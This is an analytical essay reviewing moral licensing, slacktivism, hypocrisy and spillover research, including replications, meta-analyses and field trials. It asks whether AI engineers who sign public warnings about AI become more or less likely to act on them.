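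Most of the replications were too small to distinguish a weak effect from none. If the originals were typical of Blanken's collection, with about 40 people per group, the replications had about 100 per group. A study of that size has roughly a 59% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 and an 18% chance of detecting 0.15. Of the 18 or so findings that originally showed licensing, about ten should therefore have replicated if the average effect were 0.31, and about three if it were 0.15. The audit is strong evidence against the early meta-analyses, at least for online experiments, but is compatible with a small effect. Donnelly and colleagues also left open whether the original effects were false or merely exaggerated.

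The 8% estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 25 findings, and its interval runs from about 1% to 26%. The experiments had little in common, with first acts ranging from praying to endorsing Barack Obama for president. Some had no neutral baseline. One, for example, compared writing about helping someone with writing about hurting someone, so even a successful replication could have shown compensation for the hurtful act rather than licensing. The results come from slides, which give less detail than a full paper would.

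The meaning of some materials may also have changed. Donnelly and colleagues noted that statements about race written in 2011 might strike people differently a decade later, and they removed one study from the totals for this kind of reason. They repeated another at a different time of year because it was about holiday gifts. These precautions make it less likely that outdated questions explain the whole decline, though they could still explain a few of the failures.

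The most serious limit is that every replication took place online. The team left out experiments that required participants to visit a laboratory or meet another person, and people who answer a survey at home usually have nobody watching them. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a later meta-analysis, attributes many failed online replications to the lack of an observer. The audit is therefore better evidence about private good deeds than about public ones, such as when an engineer signs a public letter and goes back to work among colleagues who have read it.

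## How an audience changes the effect

An engineer who signs a public letter knows her colleagues will see her name on it. The explanations of licensing considered so far concern what people think of themselves, but Merritt and colleagues also asked whether licensing might depend mainly on how people appear to others. If it does, experiments on people alone at their computers would miss it, and public warnings about AI might license later conduct even if private good deeds rarely do.

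### Earning and keeping a good opinion

In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella and colleagues offered an explanation based on reputation. People can't see one another's characters, so they judge by what others do and say. They prefer to work with people who have a good reputation, and are readier to help them. Rotella and colleagues suggested that keeping a good reputation takes less time, effort or money than earning it. A person whom others already admire can therefore do a little less and still be admired.

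An invented example shows how this could produce licensing. Priya and Tom join the same office, where their new colleagues think each has a 50% chance of being a generous person. The colleagues treat someone as generous if they put that chance at 70% or more. Priya spends a Saturday helping at the office's charity event, which generous people are nine times as likely to do as others. The odds that she is generous rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a 90% chance. Tom was away that weekend, so his odds stay at 1:1.

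On Monday a colleague collects money for a retiring cleaner. Generous people give to such collections 75% of the time and others 25% of the time, so giving triples the odds that someone is generous and refusing divides them by three. If Priya refuses, her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so her colleagues still see a 75% chance that she is generous. Tom would be at 75% if he gave and 25% if he refused. If both care only about reaching 70%, Priya keeps her money and Tom gives. An experimenter would call this difference moral licensing, although Priya may not have felt proud of what she did on Saturday.

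After a second refusal, the estimated chance that Priya is generous would fall to 50%, so she would give to the next collection. She also couldn't steal from the envelope. If generous people are only a fiftieth as likely to steal as others, a theft would cut the odds that she is generous from 9:1 to 9:50, or about 15%. The account therefore predicts small lapses after a good deed. Rotella and colleagues said explicitly that nobody should expect a donor to steal a car.

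This resembles the moral credits account, except that Priya relies on her colleagues' opinion of her, not her own. If this explanation is right, licensing requires the same people to know about both acts. She gains no licence from people who never heard what she did on Saturday. If nobody could see whether she gave on Monday, what she did on Saturday would make no difference either, because someone who cared only about her reputation would keep the money anyway.

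This means a symbolic gesture can replace a real sacrifice even when the person is insincere and feels no guilt. If Martin, the hypocrite who signed the warning, wanted badly enough to look thoughtful, he might have turned down a project to get the same reputation had there been no letter to sign. The letter would then have replaced that sacrifice. But it could have replaced a resignation only if people whose opinion he valued expected him to resign, and his colleagues, who are staying too, probably don't.

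### Experiments with and without an observer

Rotella and colleagues tested the account by pooling 115 licensing experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants chose. They counted participants as unobserved if they were alone in a laboratory or online, as having others present if they filled in a questionnaire in a shared classroom, and as explicitly observed if they answered the experimenter directly. The coders agreed closely but lacked the details to classify 35 studies.

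| Setting | Effects | People | Uncorrected effect (g) | Corrected effect (g) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Others present | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Explicitly observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |

To correct for publication bias, the researchers fitted 36 statistical models. The models differed in whether licensing exists, whether its strength varies between studies, and whether and how journals select results. The corrected effect is an average across the models, with more weight on those that fit the data better. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. For a reader who started at even odds, a factor of 9.14 makes licensing in front of an observer about 90% likely to be real.

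The figures in the unobserved row come from the paper's abstract and summary table. The results text instead gives an effect of −0.02 and a Bayes factor of 0.36. The effect is about zero either way, but the evidence against licensing is about nine to one with a Bayes factor of 0.11 and less than three to one with 0.36. The summary table also lists a 26% probability that licensing occurs when people are unobserved, which fits 0.36 and not 0.11, so the weaker evidence may be correct.

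The estimated effect of 0.51 for observed choices is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The lower end is zero because models without any licensing still have about a tenth of the probability. When the researchers tried other starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 and the Bayes factor ranged from 18.88 down to 0.73, a value that slightly favors no effect. Oddly, the corrected effect is zero when other people are in the room but 0.51 when someone is looking. Before correction, the three averages rise in steps, as they should if licensing grows with the sense of being watched. After correction, the case for an audience effect depends entirely on 11 results.

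Those 11 studies were very small, with an average of about 25 people per group. A study of that size needs to measure an effect of at least about 0.55 to reach significance, so an uncorrected average of 0.65 is roughly what selective publication would produce. The unobserved studies were more than four times as large on average. Kuper and Bott fitted a line to licensing studies of different sizes, which can be used to estimate how much sample size alone might explain. For studies of the average size in each row, the line gives effects of about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.34, compared with uncorrected averages of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.65.

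On this rough calculation, sample size could account for the first two figures and about half of the third, even if reputation had no effect. The calculation uses average study sizes, and the two collections share many experiments, so it can't show that observers make no difference. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of publication bias among the observed studies. Correcting for that bias should address the problem, but there is little data to base the correction on, because no large study of observed choices exists to estimate the effect more precisely.

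These participants were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, and experiments in which people answer a researcher face to face also differ in other ways from those in which they click through a survey. In a further analysis, observation still predicted larger effects after the researchers controlled for publication status and whether the study took place online (p = .008), but they did not include sample size in that analysis.

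They also expected stronger licensing when the second act was ambiguous, as the credentials account implies. The average effect was 0.27 for the most ambiguous acts and 0.18 for the least ambiguous, a difference that chance could easily produce. Whether the two acts belonged to the same area of morality made no detectable difference either. If reputation does drive licensing, we can't tell from these results whether observers see the later act as innocent or see it as wrong but forgive it.

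### Whether online testing explains the failed replications

Rotella and colleagues argued that many replications failed because psychologists had moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet, where participants seldom have anyone to impress. The average licensing effect was 0.30 in person and less than 0.10 online. Even among participants coded as unobserved, it was 0.25 in person and 0.06 online, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .060). Sample size might explain the gap between observed and unobserved studies, but it can't by itself explain the gap between settings, because the in-person studies were larger on average.

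The researchers attributed the in-person effect among unobserved people to social cues in the laboratory, such as having just met the experimenter. That may be right, but self-image accounts also predict licensing by people who are alone, and first acts in a laboratory may be more demanding than those in an online survey. After the researchers allowed for observation and publication status, the setting made no detectable difference (p = .721).

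*No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* (Bahník and Vranka, 2022) reports a null result that is consistent with the online explanation. Despite the title, the 297 participants worked online. They sorted moving shapes by color for a small wage. Some shapes carried a bribe for sorting them the wrong way, and each wrong sort took money from a charity. One group saw only small bribes in the first half of the task and only large ones in the second, while a control group saw every size throughout. If refusing small bribes licensed people to take large ones, the first group should have been more likely than the control group to take the large bribes. Its members were, if anything, less likely to take them (p = .080).

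Nobody watched the participants, and Bahník and Vranka didn't ask their age or sex, to make the task feel more anonymous. They found no licensing, as the reputation account predicts. We would also see this result if licensing didn't exist, so the experiment can't help us choose between the two explanations.

In-person replications are more informative. In the two Dutch experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which found no licensing, an experimenter led students to separate desks or cubicles. Those in the donation experiment also learned that the experimenter would email them a reminder of their pledge, so the pledge was hardly secret. Students in cubicles may not have felt watched, but the replicators knew of no difference in setting from the original American studies except the country. If the Dutch students had no audience, the American students probably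 had none either, so the lack of an audience can't explain why the results differed.

The writing task itself may explain why flattering stories produced no licensing either online or in Dutch cubicles. Across 22 comparisons in which people wrote about moral words or traits, Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.01, compared with 0.26 in the 42 where people actually did something good. This is only a hint, because the differences between types of first act were not significant overall.

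The earliest licensing experiments also fit the reputation account badly. Monin and Miller found licensing in an anonymous survey, and again when a second experimenter collected the later answer. Rotella and colleagues advised future researchers to keep the same observer throughout, because a person may have to earn a new observer's good opinion. By that reasoning, Monin and Miller's students should have shown no licensing. The experiment with two experimenters was small, so its result may have been a fluke, but a fluke would not need to be reconciled with results from online testing.

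The move online could still account for some failures, including some in the audit of randomly chosen studies, all of which took place online. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a good or neutral first act, and also to being observed or not. Rotella and colleagues knew of only one study that had used reputation-based materials, and it was too small to be informative. By the sample-size rule used earlier, adapted to compare two effects, the experiment would need about 480 people if an observer raises licensing by 0.51, and about 2,000 if the true difference is half that size.

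### Public and private tokens

Charities also worry about "slacktivism", in which token support takes the place of real help. In 2013 a UNICEF campaign told the public, "Like us on Facebook, and we will vaccinate zero children against polio", and asked for €4 to buy vaccine instead. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* quotes the advertisement and describes the usual explanation for slacktivism. On this account, a badge or a click satisfies a person's need for self-esteem, especially in front of others, so the person has less reason to give money or time.

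Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, tested whether the effect of a token gesture depends on other people seeing it. In one study, some people received a poppy, the Canadian emblem of remembrance for the war dead, to wear in public. Others received one privately, and a third group received none. Everyone could then donate. People who had received a poppy privately gave $0.86 on average, compared with $0.34 for those who wore one in public. The researchers suggested that wearing the poppy had already satisfied people's wish to look good, whereas accepting one privately had made them think about their own values and want to act on them.

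People who received no poppy gave $0.15, so the private poppy raised giving by 71 cents and the public one by 19 cents. The public poppy was a poor way to encourage donations, but it did not reduce them. If the researchers had used a donut design and left out the no-poppy group, they would have seen only the 52-cent gap between the two poppies, which would have looked like evidence that public gestures reduce giving.

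The study therefore does not show substitution. People who wore a poppy would otherwise have given about 15 cents, so wearing it did not reduce donations on average. A few people may still have given less because of the poppy, if others gave more. But a critic who wants AI staff to stop signing public letters is comparing a public gesture with no gesture, and in the poppy study people who made no gesture gave the least on average.

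The university's news release, *Slacktivism* (2013), quoted Kristofferson as saying that declaring support publicly can make people "less likely to donate to the cause later on". This is true only compared with people who declare it privately. Many people who repeat the finding probably think it means the gesture itself did harm.

The poppy study is also a problem for the reputation account. Whoever asks for money next can see the poppy on a person's coat, so the account predicts that the wearer will refuse more comfortably than someone without a poppy. Wearers instead gave slightly more. A defender of the account could answer that a free poppy is almost no evidence of generosity. In the office example, it would hardly change the odds that the wearer is generous, so the wearer would still need to earn a reputation. The same could be true of a signature on a letter that hundreds of colleagues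 have signed.

A public gesture can sometimes leave people more willing to help than a private one. In *Sharing beyond Slacktivism* (2017), Lane and Dal Cin had young adults share a video about a social cause, either publicly or anonymously. Those who shared it publicly were more willing to volunteer afterwards, the reverse of the poppy result, but only if they seldom used social media for causes. In *Study challenges 'slacktivism' among young adults* (2017), a news report on the research, Lane suggested that sharing might draw in people who don't usually take part.

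The two findings may differ because Lane and Dal Cin measured willingness to volunteer, while Kristofferson and his colleagues collected money. Agreeing to volunteer is a way of looking good, and it takes no effort until the day arrives. How committed the participants already were may also matter. *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* argues that online posts are most likely to replace effort among activists who already see the cause as part of their identity, because posting a symbol of it makes them feel prematurely that they have become the person they want to be.

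Lane and Dal Cin's result only partly supports this argument. Public sharing did not motivate people who were already engaged, but it did not detectably discourage them either. The effect on engaged people matters for AI staff because many who sign warnings about AI have thought about the danger for years. They resemble the committed activists more than the students who had never shared a campaign video.

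### When observers excuse a wrong

The reputation account assumes that observers judge a lapse more leniently when the person has a good record. Experiments on observers mostly support this. According to *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, people condemn a hit-and-run driver or an unfaithful spouse less if they know the person has helped the homeless. Employees also tolerate more abuse from a supervisor who has behaved well in the past. There is still less research on observers than on how people excuse themselves.

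A good record can also make wrongdoing look worse. In *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010), participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought teenage drug use, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, who looked like a hypocrite. As with the executive who passed over Black employees, a good deed in the same moral domain as the wrong excused it only when the conduct was ambiguous.

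Warning about AI and building it clearly fall in the same moral domain, so the warning should protect an engineer's reputation only among people who think her work might be acceptable. People who see the work as plainly wrong will think the warning makes her a hypocrite. The warning can also change how people judge the work. If she writes that systems like hers could kill millions, readers will find it harder to see building them as innocent. But if she adds that she stays to make them safer, readers who accept this innocent explanation may think better of her than if she had kept quiet.

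Effron and Monin asked people to judge strangers described in writing. An engineer's colleagues know her work in more detail and share her reasons for excusing it, so they may be more forgiving than those participants. People who fear AI and have never met her may be less forgiving.

### Why people condemn hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that hypocrites anger people by sending a false signal. When someone condemns a wrong, listeners infer that the speaker doesn't commit it. In their experiments, condemning a wrong convinced people of the speaker's good conduct even more than a direct claim to behave well. A man who says that wasting energy is immoral seems more likely to switch off his lights than one who says he always does so. If people then learn that he leaves his house lit all night, they feel misled. Participants judged such hypocrites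 more harshly than people who had lied directly about their own conduct.

This explanation predicts that hypocrites who don't mislead anyone should escape much of the blame. The researchers tested this with "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. They contradicted their own values as much as other hypocrites did, but participants judged them far less harshly. Hypocrites who admitted something unrelated were not judged as leniently, so honest hypocrites weren't just being rewarded for seeming humble.

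Many AI staff who warn about their own field are honest hypocrites in this sense, or close to it. If an engineer's employer is listed beside her name on an open letter, she can hardly mislead readers about where she works. She could still send a false signal about what she does there, for instance if readers assume that she works on safety when she is making the models more capable. Saying that the whole industry moves too fast would not correct that impression, because she would not be admitting her own part in it.

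Honesty may not protect her completely. The tobacco firm's vice president deceived nobody, yet students in the experiment by O'Connor and his colleagues still saw some hypocrisy in his campaigning. One way to reconcile the findings is that an honest hypocrite admits a fault and claims no virtue, while the vice president could feel virtuous about his volunteering. The students' criticism was also mild, averaging below the midpoint of the scale. An engineer who says "I am part of the problem" should therefore meet less hostility than one who presents her warning as an act of courage.

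That leniency could weaken the pressure to resign. Suppose Ines drafted a resignation letter partly because she feared her friends would despise her for staying. If admitting the conflict openly made them more sympathetic, it removed that reason, whether or not it eased her guilt. Jordan and her colleagues measured only what observers thought, so they could not tell whether honest hypocrites kept doing wrong for longer. But an admission also gives friends something to ask about later, and a friend who was sympathetic in the first year may be less so in the third, when Ines is still saying the same thing and doing the same job.

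## When a small first act leads to more action and when to less

Ines's admission could also make her more likely to leave. Having said publicly that her work is dangerous, she may start to see herself as someone who acts on that danger, and find it harder to continue the work. In the audit by Donnelly and colleagues, good deeds led to further good deeds more often than they excused bad ones. Whether a gesture replaces action or leads to it may therefore depend on the kind of gesture, or on how the person later thinks about it.

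### Learning one's values from one's own acts

The usual explanation for why a small first act leads to more action is self-perception theory, which Bem set out in 1972. As Ferguson and colleagues describe it, people sometimes infer their attitudes and character from what they have done. They then act consistently with that self-image, partly to keep it stable and partly because past behavior is a convenient guide when they are unsure. For example, a man who gives to a charity concludes that he is the kind of person who gives, so he gives again.

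The moral credentials account and self-perception theory both start from the idea that a good deed is evidence of character. In the credentials account, that evidence makes a doubtful act look innocent, while in self-perception theory it gives the person a standard to live up to. A man who has just hired a well-qualified woman could reason either way, and neither theory predicts which way he will go.

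Self-perception theory predicts that acts that demand a large sacrifice should have more influence than easy ones. Suppose Ines isn't sure whether she is someone who makes sacrifices for her principles, and puts the chance at 50%. Suppose also that 90% of people like that would sign a warning letter, but so would 60% of everyone else. Signing then raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a chance of 60%. If she instead gives a month's pay to a campaign for stricter AI laws, which 30% of principled people would do and only 3% of others, the odds rise to 10:1, or about 91%. She learns more about herself from the donation because few people would make it unless they cared.

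With the same figures, she would learn more about herself by refusing to sign than by signing. Only 10% of principled people would refuse, compared with 40% of others, so a refusal would lower the chance that she is principled from 50% to 20%. Refusing such an easy gesture is fairly strong evidence against commitment, even though making it is only weak evidence of commitment.

Self-perception theory also predicts that a first act will encourage a second only if the two are alike. A woman who concludes from her recycling that she is an environmentalist has a reason to take the bus, but no new reason to be honest about her taxes.

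### The foot in the door

In 1966, Freedman and Fraser published the classic foot-in-the-door experiments, in which a small request comes before a larger one. In one, they asked householders in California to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Of those who heard just this request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had earlier asked to display a small sign about safe driving.

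Other householders had first heard a less similar request, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful. Just under half of them later agreed to the lawn sign. Each group had only around 20 people, so these percentages are rough. But even the unrelated petition seems to have had a large effect, which counts against the prediction that the two acts must be alike. A defender could answer that signers came to see themselves as supporters of good causes in general. But if people can draw conclusions that broad, it is hard to say in advance which acts count as alike.

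Ferguson and colleagues' pooled estimate for experiments of this kind was the largest in their review, but two features of the method limit what it implies about AI staff. Researchers also find the effect with requests that have no moral content, such as taking part in market research, so some of it may come from a habit of saying yes. And in every one of these experiments, somebody makes the second request, whereas campaigners don't usually follow up an open letter by asking the engineers who signed it to resign.

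### Signing or refusing a petition

Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, tested a gesture much closer to an open letter, signing a petition. They ran their experiment online soon after the July 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado. Two real petitions were open on the White House website, one for a ban on assault rifles and one against it. Participants read the petition that matched their views, and the researchers invited about two thirds of them, chosen at random, to sign it. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $5 bonus to give away. Half the participants could give to a group on their own side of the gun debate, and the other half to a charity that promotes children's reading.

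The averages in the table that include people who gave nothing come from multiplying the share who gave by the average gift among givers.

| | Not invited to sign | Invited and signed | Invited but did not sign | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gun-related group** | | | | |
| People | 114 | 170 | 96 | 266 |
| Gave something | 46.5% | 62.9% | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| Average gift, including zeros | $0.78 | $1.20 | $0.84 | $1.07 |
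| **Reading charity** | | | | |
| People | 116 | 159 | 104 | 263 |
| Gave something | 58.6% | 63.5% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Average gift among givers | $1.99 | $2.25 | $2.58 | $2.37 |
| Average gift, including zeros | $1.17 | $1.43 | $1.41 | $1.42 |

Lee and Hsieh found that signers were more likely than the control group to give to the related cause, and interpreted this as consistency. Among people who gave to the reading charity, those who had refused to sign gave more than the control group. Lee and Hsieh interpreted this as moral cleansing after an uncomfortable refusal.

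Both conclusions depend on comparing people who chose to sign, or chose not to, with a control group that includes both kinds of people. Someone who cares enough about guns to sign a petition probably cares enough to donate as well. Lee and Hsieh found that signers were still more likely to give (p = .01) after adjusting for age, sex, education, past giving and attitudes, but adjustment can only remove differences that the researchers measured.

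Another weakness of the cleansing result is that it leaves out everyone who gave nothing. People who refused to sign were slightly less likely to give to the reading charity, but those who gave donated more than the signers who gave. Counting everyone, refusers gave an average of $1.41 and signers $1.43. Even if refusing made people feel they had something to make up for, it doesn't seem to have raised more for the charity than signing did.

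The invitation to sign was randomly assigned, so the most reliable comparison is between everyone invited and everyone who wasn't. Across both charities, the invited group gave $1.25 on average and the control group $0.98 (reported p = .01). This comparison is also the relevant one for a critic who wants fewer open letters, because the invitation raised the average gift when it should have lowered it if signing replaced giving for many people.

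Each participant had only a one in ten chance of winning the $5, so deciding to give it all away cost 50 cents on average. Lee and Hsieh suggested that licensing might need a stronger temptation than this. They also asked participants how likely they were to take ten other actions. Signers were more willing than the control group to sign future petitions and write to the government, but no more willing to protest, volunteer or go to a community meeting. By analogy, an engineer who signs one letter might be more likely to sign another without being any more likely to resign.

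### What the first act cost

Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that whether a good deed leads to more good deeds depends on its cost. People who do something costly conclude that they are generous and go on to behave generously. They learn little about themselves from a free act, so they may not stay consistent with it and may even behave worse. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment supported this. *Altruism begets altruism* reports that people randomly assigned to make a costly donation were more likely to behave honestly afterwards.

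Comparing large and small sacrifices is a useful test because the moral-credit and self-perception theories make opposite predictions. If good deeds earn moral credits, a large sacrifice should earn more credit than a small one and excuse a worse lapse. If people instead infer their character from their actions, as self-perception theory holds, the large sacrifice should do more to encourage good behavior. Gneezy and colleagues' results favor self-perception theory for costly acts. But that theory can't explain why a free gesture would make people behave worse, since a gesture from which they learn nothing about themselves should leave their behavior unchanged. Explaining that effect would require a second process, such as moral credits.

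Other evidence on whether more demanding first acts lead to more action is mixed. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Burger, which found that people were more likely to accept a second request when the first was larger. But small acts can also have an effect, since a small sign in the window greatly increased agreement to a later request in California. Rotella and colleagues' data also weakly suggest that real good deeds license more than writing about moral traits, which is evidence against the idea that more demanding acts lead to more action.

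If the effect of a first act does depend on how much a person sacrifices for it, signing the same letter could affect two people's later actions differently. Martin's employer might welcome the letter and mention it to journalists, while Ines's might deny promotion to anyone who signs. Signing would then be a sacrifice for Ines but not for Martin. Critics usually describe a signature as token support, which is accurate only when signing is safe.

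### How people look back on a good deed

Other researchers tried to explain the difference by how people think about what they have done. Hannah may feel that she has done her share if she remembers her morning at the food bank as packing forty boxes, but she may see how much more she could do if she remembers it as a sign that she cares about people who go hungry.

Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, argued that whether a past deed leads to licensing or consistency depends on how concretely people remember it. Concrete memories should lead people to balance one deed against another, while abstract ones should remind them of who they want to be. Because people tend to remember recent deeds more concretely than distant ones, the age of a memory should have a similar effect. In their third study, participants recalled something moral or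 immoral in either concrete or abstract terms, then said how willing they were to donate real money to charity. After concrete recall, those who remembered a moral deed tended to be less willing to donate than those who remembered an immoral one. Abstract recall tended to produce the opposite pattern. The study used a donut design, which has no neutral control condition, so it can't separate licensing from making up for past wrongs.

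Rotella and Barclay (2020), in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, found neither effect. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Rotella and Barclay were trying to replicate Conway and Peetz's finding that people who recalled a recent good deed gave less than people who recalled a recent bad one. Instead, people who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad or neutral one. Donnelly and colleagues later retested two of the paper's findings and found a consistency effect both times.

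Rotella and Barclay checked that the memory task had worked as intended and suggested that licensing and cleansing rarely occur online. That could explain why recalling a good deed didn't reduce giving, but not why it increased giving. If the lack of an audience online had only removed the memory's effect, people who recalled a good deed would have given about as much as the neutral group.

In *Doing Good Leads to More Good*, Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012) had found a similar increase. They asked people to recall their own good deeds, their bad deeds or recent conversations. Those who recalled good deeds gave nearly twice as much to charity as either of the other groups. The conversations served as a neutral baseline, so compensation for bad deeds can't explain the result.

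The most direct retest, *Does Conceptual Abstraction Moderate Whether Past Moral Deeds Motivate Consistency* (Martuza and Kim, 2024), is a registered report that repeated and extended Conway and Peetz's work. It found that past good deeds encouraged more good behavior, with no evidence of compensation. FORRT's database classes this as a failed replication because the original claim was that how people remember a deed can reverse its effect, and retests have so far found only the increase.

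A related proposal distinguishes progress towards a goal from commitment to it. A couple who put £500 towards a house may think they are £500 closer and relax, or decide that they must really want the house and save harder. Susewind and Hoelzl applied this distinction to morality in 2014. In Donnelly and colleagues' summary, people who saw their past good conduct as progress towards a moral value tended towards licensing, while those who saw it as commitment to the value tended towards consistency. Ines could see her signature as raising the alarm, which is a task she can finish, or as taking a side, which would require her to keep acting like someone on that side.

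Mullen and Monin's 2016 review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, groups the proposed conditions under five themes: how abstractly people think, whether they see the first act as progress or as commitment, how strongly they identify with a cause, whether they reflect on their values, and how ambiguous the second act is. Most of these fit a broad pattern in which people tend to stay consistent when they focus on what their deed shows about their values, and to license themselves when they focus on what they accomplished. Even then, they tend not to license themselves if the second act would clearly betray an identity they value.

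The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the number of themes suggests. Mullen and Monin found many studies in which a condition significantly changed the effect of a good deed, but almost none that showed both significant consistency and significant licensing or compensation. This can happen in a hypothetical experiment with 200 people in each of four groups. Suppose people in the two neutral groups give $3 on average, people who recall a good deed concretely give $2.70, and people who recall one abstractly give $3.30. With a standard deviation of $2, each effect is d = 0.15, or 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. But the two effects differ from each other by 60 cents, or 2.1 standard errors, which is significant. A researcher could then report that abstraction changes how people respond to a good deed without having shown either licensing or consistency.

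In a similar synthesis, Effron and Conway argued in 2015 that people stay consistent when a good deed makes them think of morality as part of who they are, for instance because the deed was costly. Ferguson and colleagues sorted experiments by whether the first act drew attention to identity or only to behavior, and concluded that no current theory, including Effron and Conway's, readily explained their results. Donnelly and colleagues listed cost, abstraction, time, and progress versus commitment on slides whose heading described the difference as "not well-understood". Their audit covered a wide range of first acts but included no comparisons of costly with costless giving or of progress with commitment.

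### From one green habit to another

Environmental researchers study the same question as "spillover", the effect of one environmentally friendly behavior on another. Since both acts belong to the same domain, self-perception theory predicts that the first will make the second more likely. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Truelove and co-workers in which people induced to recycle became more supportive of a campus green fund.

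By contrast, Werfel reported in 2017 that reminding people what they had done to save energy lowered their support for government action on climate change. Later tests have mostly failed to find such a drop. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports a preregistered online replication of one such study with 1,765 people. Recalling their past green behavior did not make them less supportive. Comparing two halves of a sample that large would reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, so the null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

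Chatelain and colleagues reported in 2018 that just imagining green behavior made people less willing to do more of it. When Donnelly and colleagues tried to replicate a finding from that paper, they found consistency instead.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of spillover experiments, Maki and co-workers found that encouraging one green behavior slightly raised people's intentions to do others, but made almost no difference to what they actually did or which policies they supported. It is easy to intend to live up to a new self-image, so experiments that measure only intentions may overstate how much a first act increases later action.

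### Believing that enough is already being done

A gesture can reduce further action without changing how people see themselves. If people think somebody is already dealing with a problem, they have less reason to pay for a solution. In Thunström's model of prayer, a Christian who believes her prayer has helped the victims sees less need to send money, regardless of how moral she feels.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested this idea with climate policy in six experiments published in 2019. They asked participants to imagine being policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also introduce a nudge, which steers people's choices without forcing them. Under this nudge, electricity companies would put customers on a green energy plan unless they opted out. Choosing the nudge did not prevent participants from also choosing the tax.

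In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% chose the tax when it was the only option. When the nudge was also available, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. A repeat with about twice as many people found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, that was not quite statistically significant (p = .069). The average reduction across all the climate experiments was d = 0.30.

The researchers ruled out that people simply dislike introducing two policies at once. In another experiment, support for the expensive tax fell from 45% to 26% when the cheap green energy nudge was available. A nudge that enrolled workers in pension plans made no difference to support for the tax, which was 44% with or without it. Support for the green energy nudge stayed at about 86% even when people were asked about the tax first.

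Moral licensing explains these results poorly, because participants in the early experiments saw both policies before choosing either, so they hadn't yet done anything to feel good about. A later experiment separated the two explanations more clearly.

| What participants did | Chose the carbon tax |
|---|---|
| Decided on the tax before hearing of the nudge | 61% |
| Read about both, then decided | 45% |
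| Decided on the nudge, then on the tax | 43% |

If approving the nudge had licensed people to reject the tax, support should have been clearly lower in the last group than in the middle one. The gap was two points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .575), so knowing about the nudge seems to have been enough to lower support. The effect also appeared among people with expertise. Among 321 graduates of a public policy school, 76% chose the carbon tax when they considered it first, compared with 59% when they considered the nudge first.

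Participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected wishful thinking, since people who don't want to pay have a reason to believe in a painless solution. In their last experiment, they tried to correct this belief. When participants considered the nudge first and learned nothing more, 60% chose the tax, compared with 70% when they considered the tax first (p = .064). Among those told how little the nudge would cut total emissions, 72% chose the tax. Telling people that the tax revenue could lower other taxes worked equally well (73%). Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

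All of these choices were hypothetical, but the experiments suggest a form of substitution that studies of the signers alone would miss. Even if the signers stay as committed as ever, voters who read that hundreds of engineers have signed a warning may assume that the industry is dealing with the danger and care less about government regulation. The last experiment also suggests that the letter could reduce this effect by stating plainly how little it will achieve without new laws.

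The same belief could affect Ines. If she decided not to resign because she thought the letter would bring about regulation, a friend could get her to reconsider by convincing her that it won't. If signing had instead made her feel that she had done her part, the friend's argument would probably have less effect, because she would still have taken a stand.

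## Evidence from households, workplaces and professional advice

Most of the experiments so far took place in a single session, but a few researchers have tracked what people do at home or at work, sometimes for a year or more. Others have studied advisers who disclose a conflict of interest and then give their advice anyway, which is the closest experimental parallel to warning about a danger while continuing to create it.

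### Saving water and using more electricity

In a 2013 field experiment, Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues tested whether a water-saving campaign also changed how much electricity people used. They recorded the water and electricity use of 154 apartments and gave some residents weekly feedback on their water use. Those residents used 6.0% less water but 5.6% more electricity than the control group. The researchers ruled out the possibility that residents used more electricity simply because they had saved money on water.

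The researchers described the result as consistent with moral licensing but did not establish its cause. Residents may instead have paid less attention to their lights because they were thinking about their showers. The experiment was also small and provided only six weeks of feedback.

Later trials were larger, and none of those in the table below found the same increase. Kažukauskas, Asmare and colleagues ran one in Sweden (*The Spillover Effects of Real-Time Social Comparison Information on Water and Energy*, 2025). They also summarize earlier trials by Carlsson and co-workers in Colombia, Bonan and co-workers in Italy, and Jessoe and colleagues in California (*Spillovers from Behavioral Interventions*, 2021). Goette and Lim ran another in university residences in Singapore (*Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, 2025).

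| Trial | Homes | Effect on water use | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiefenbeck, Massachusetts | 154 | −6.0% | +5.6% |
| Carlsson, Colombia | 768 | −6.2% | None overall |
| Jessoe, California | 7,341 | −4.9% | None overall, −2.2% in summer |
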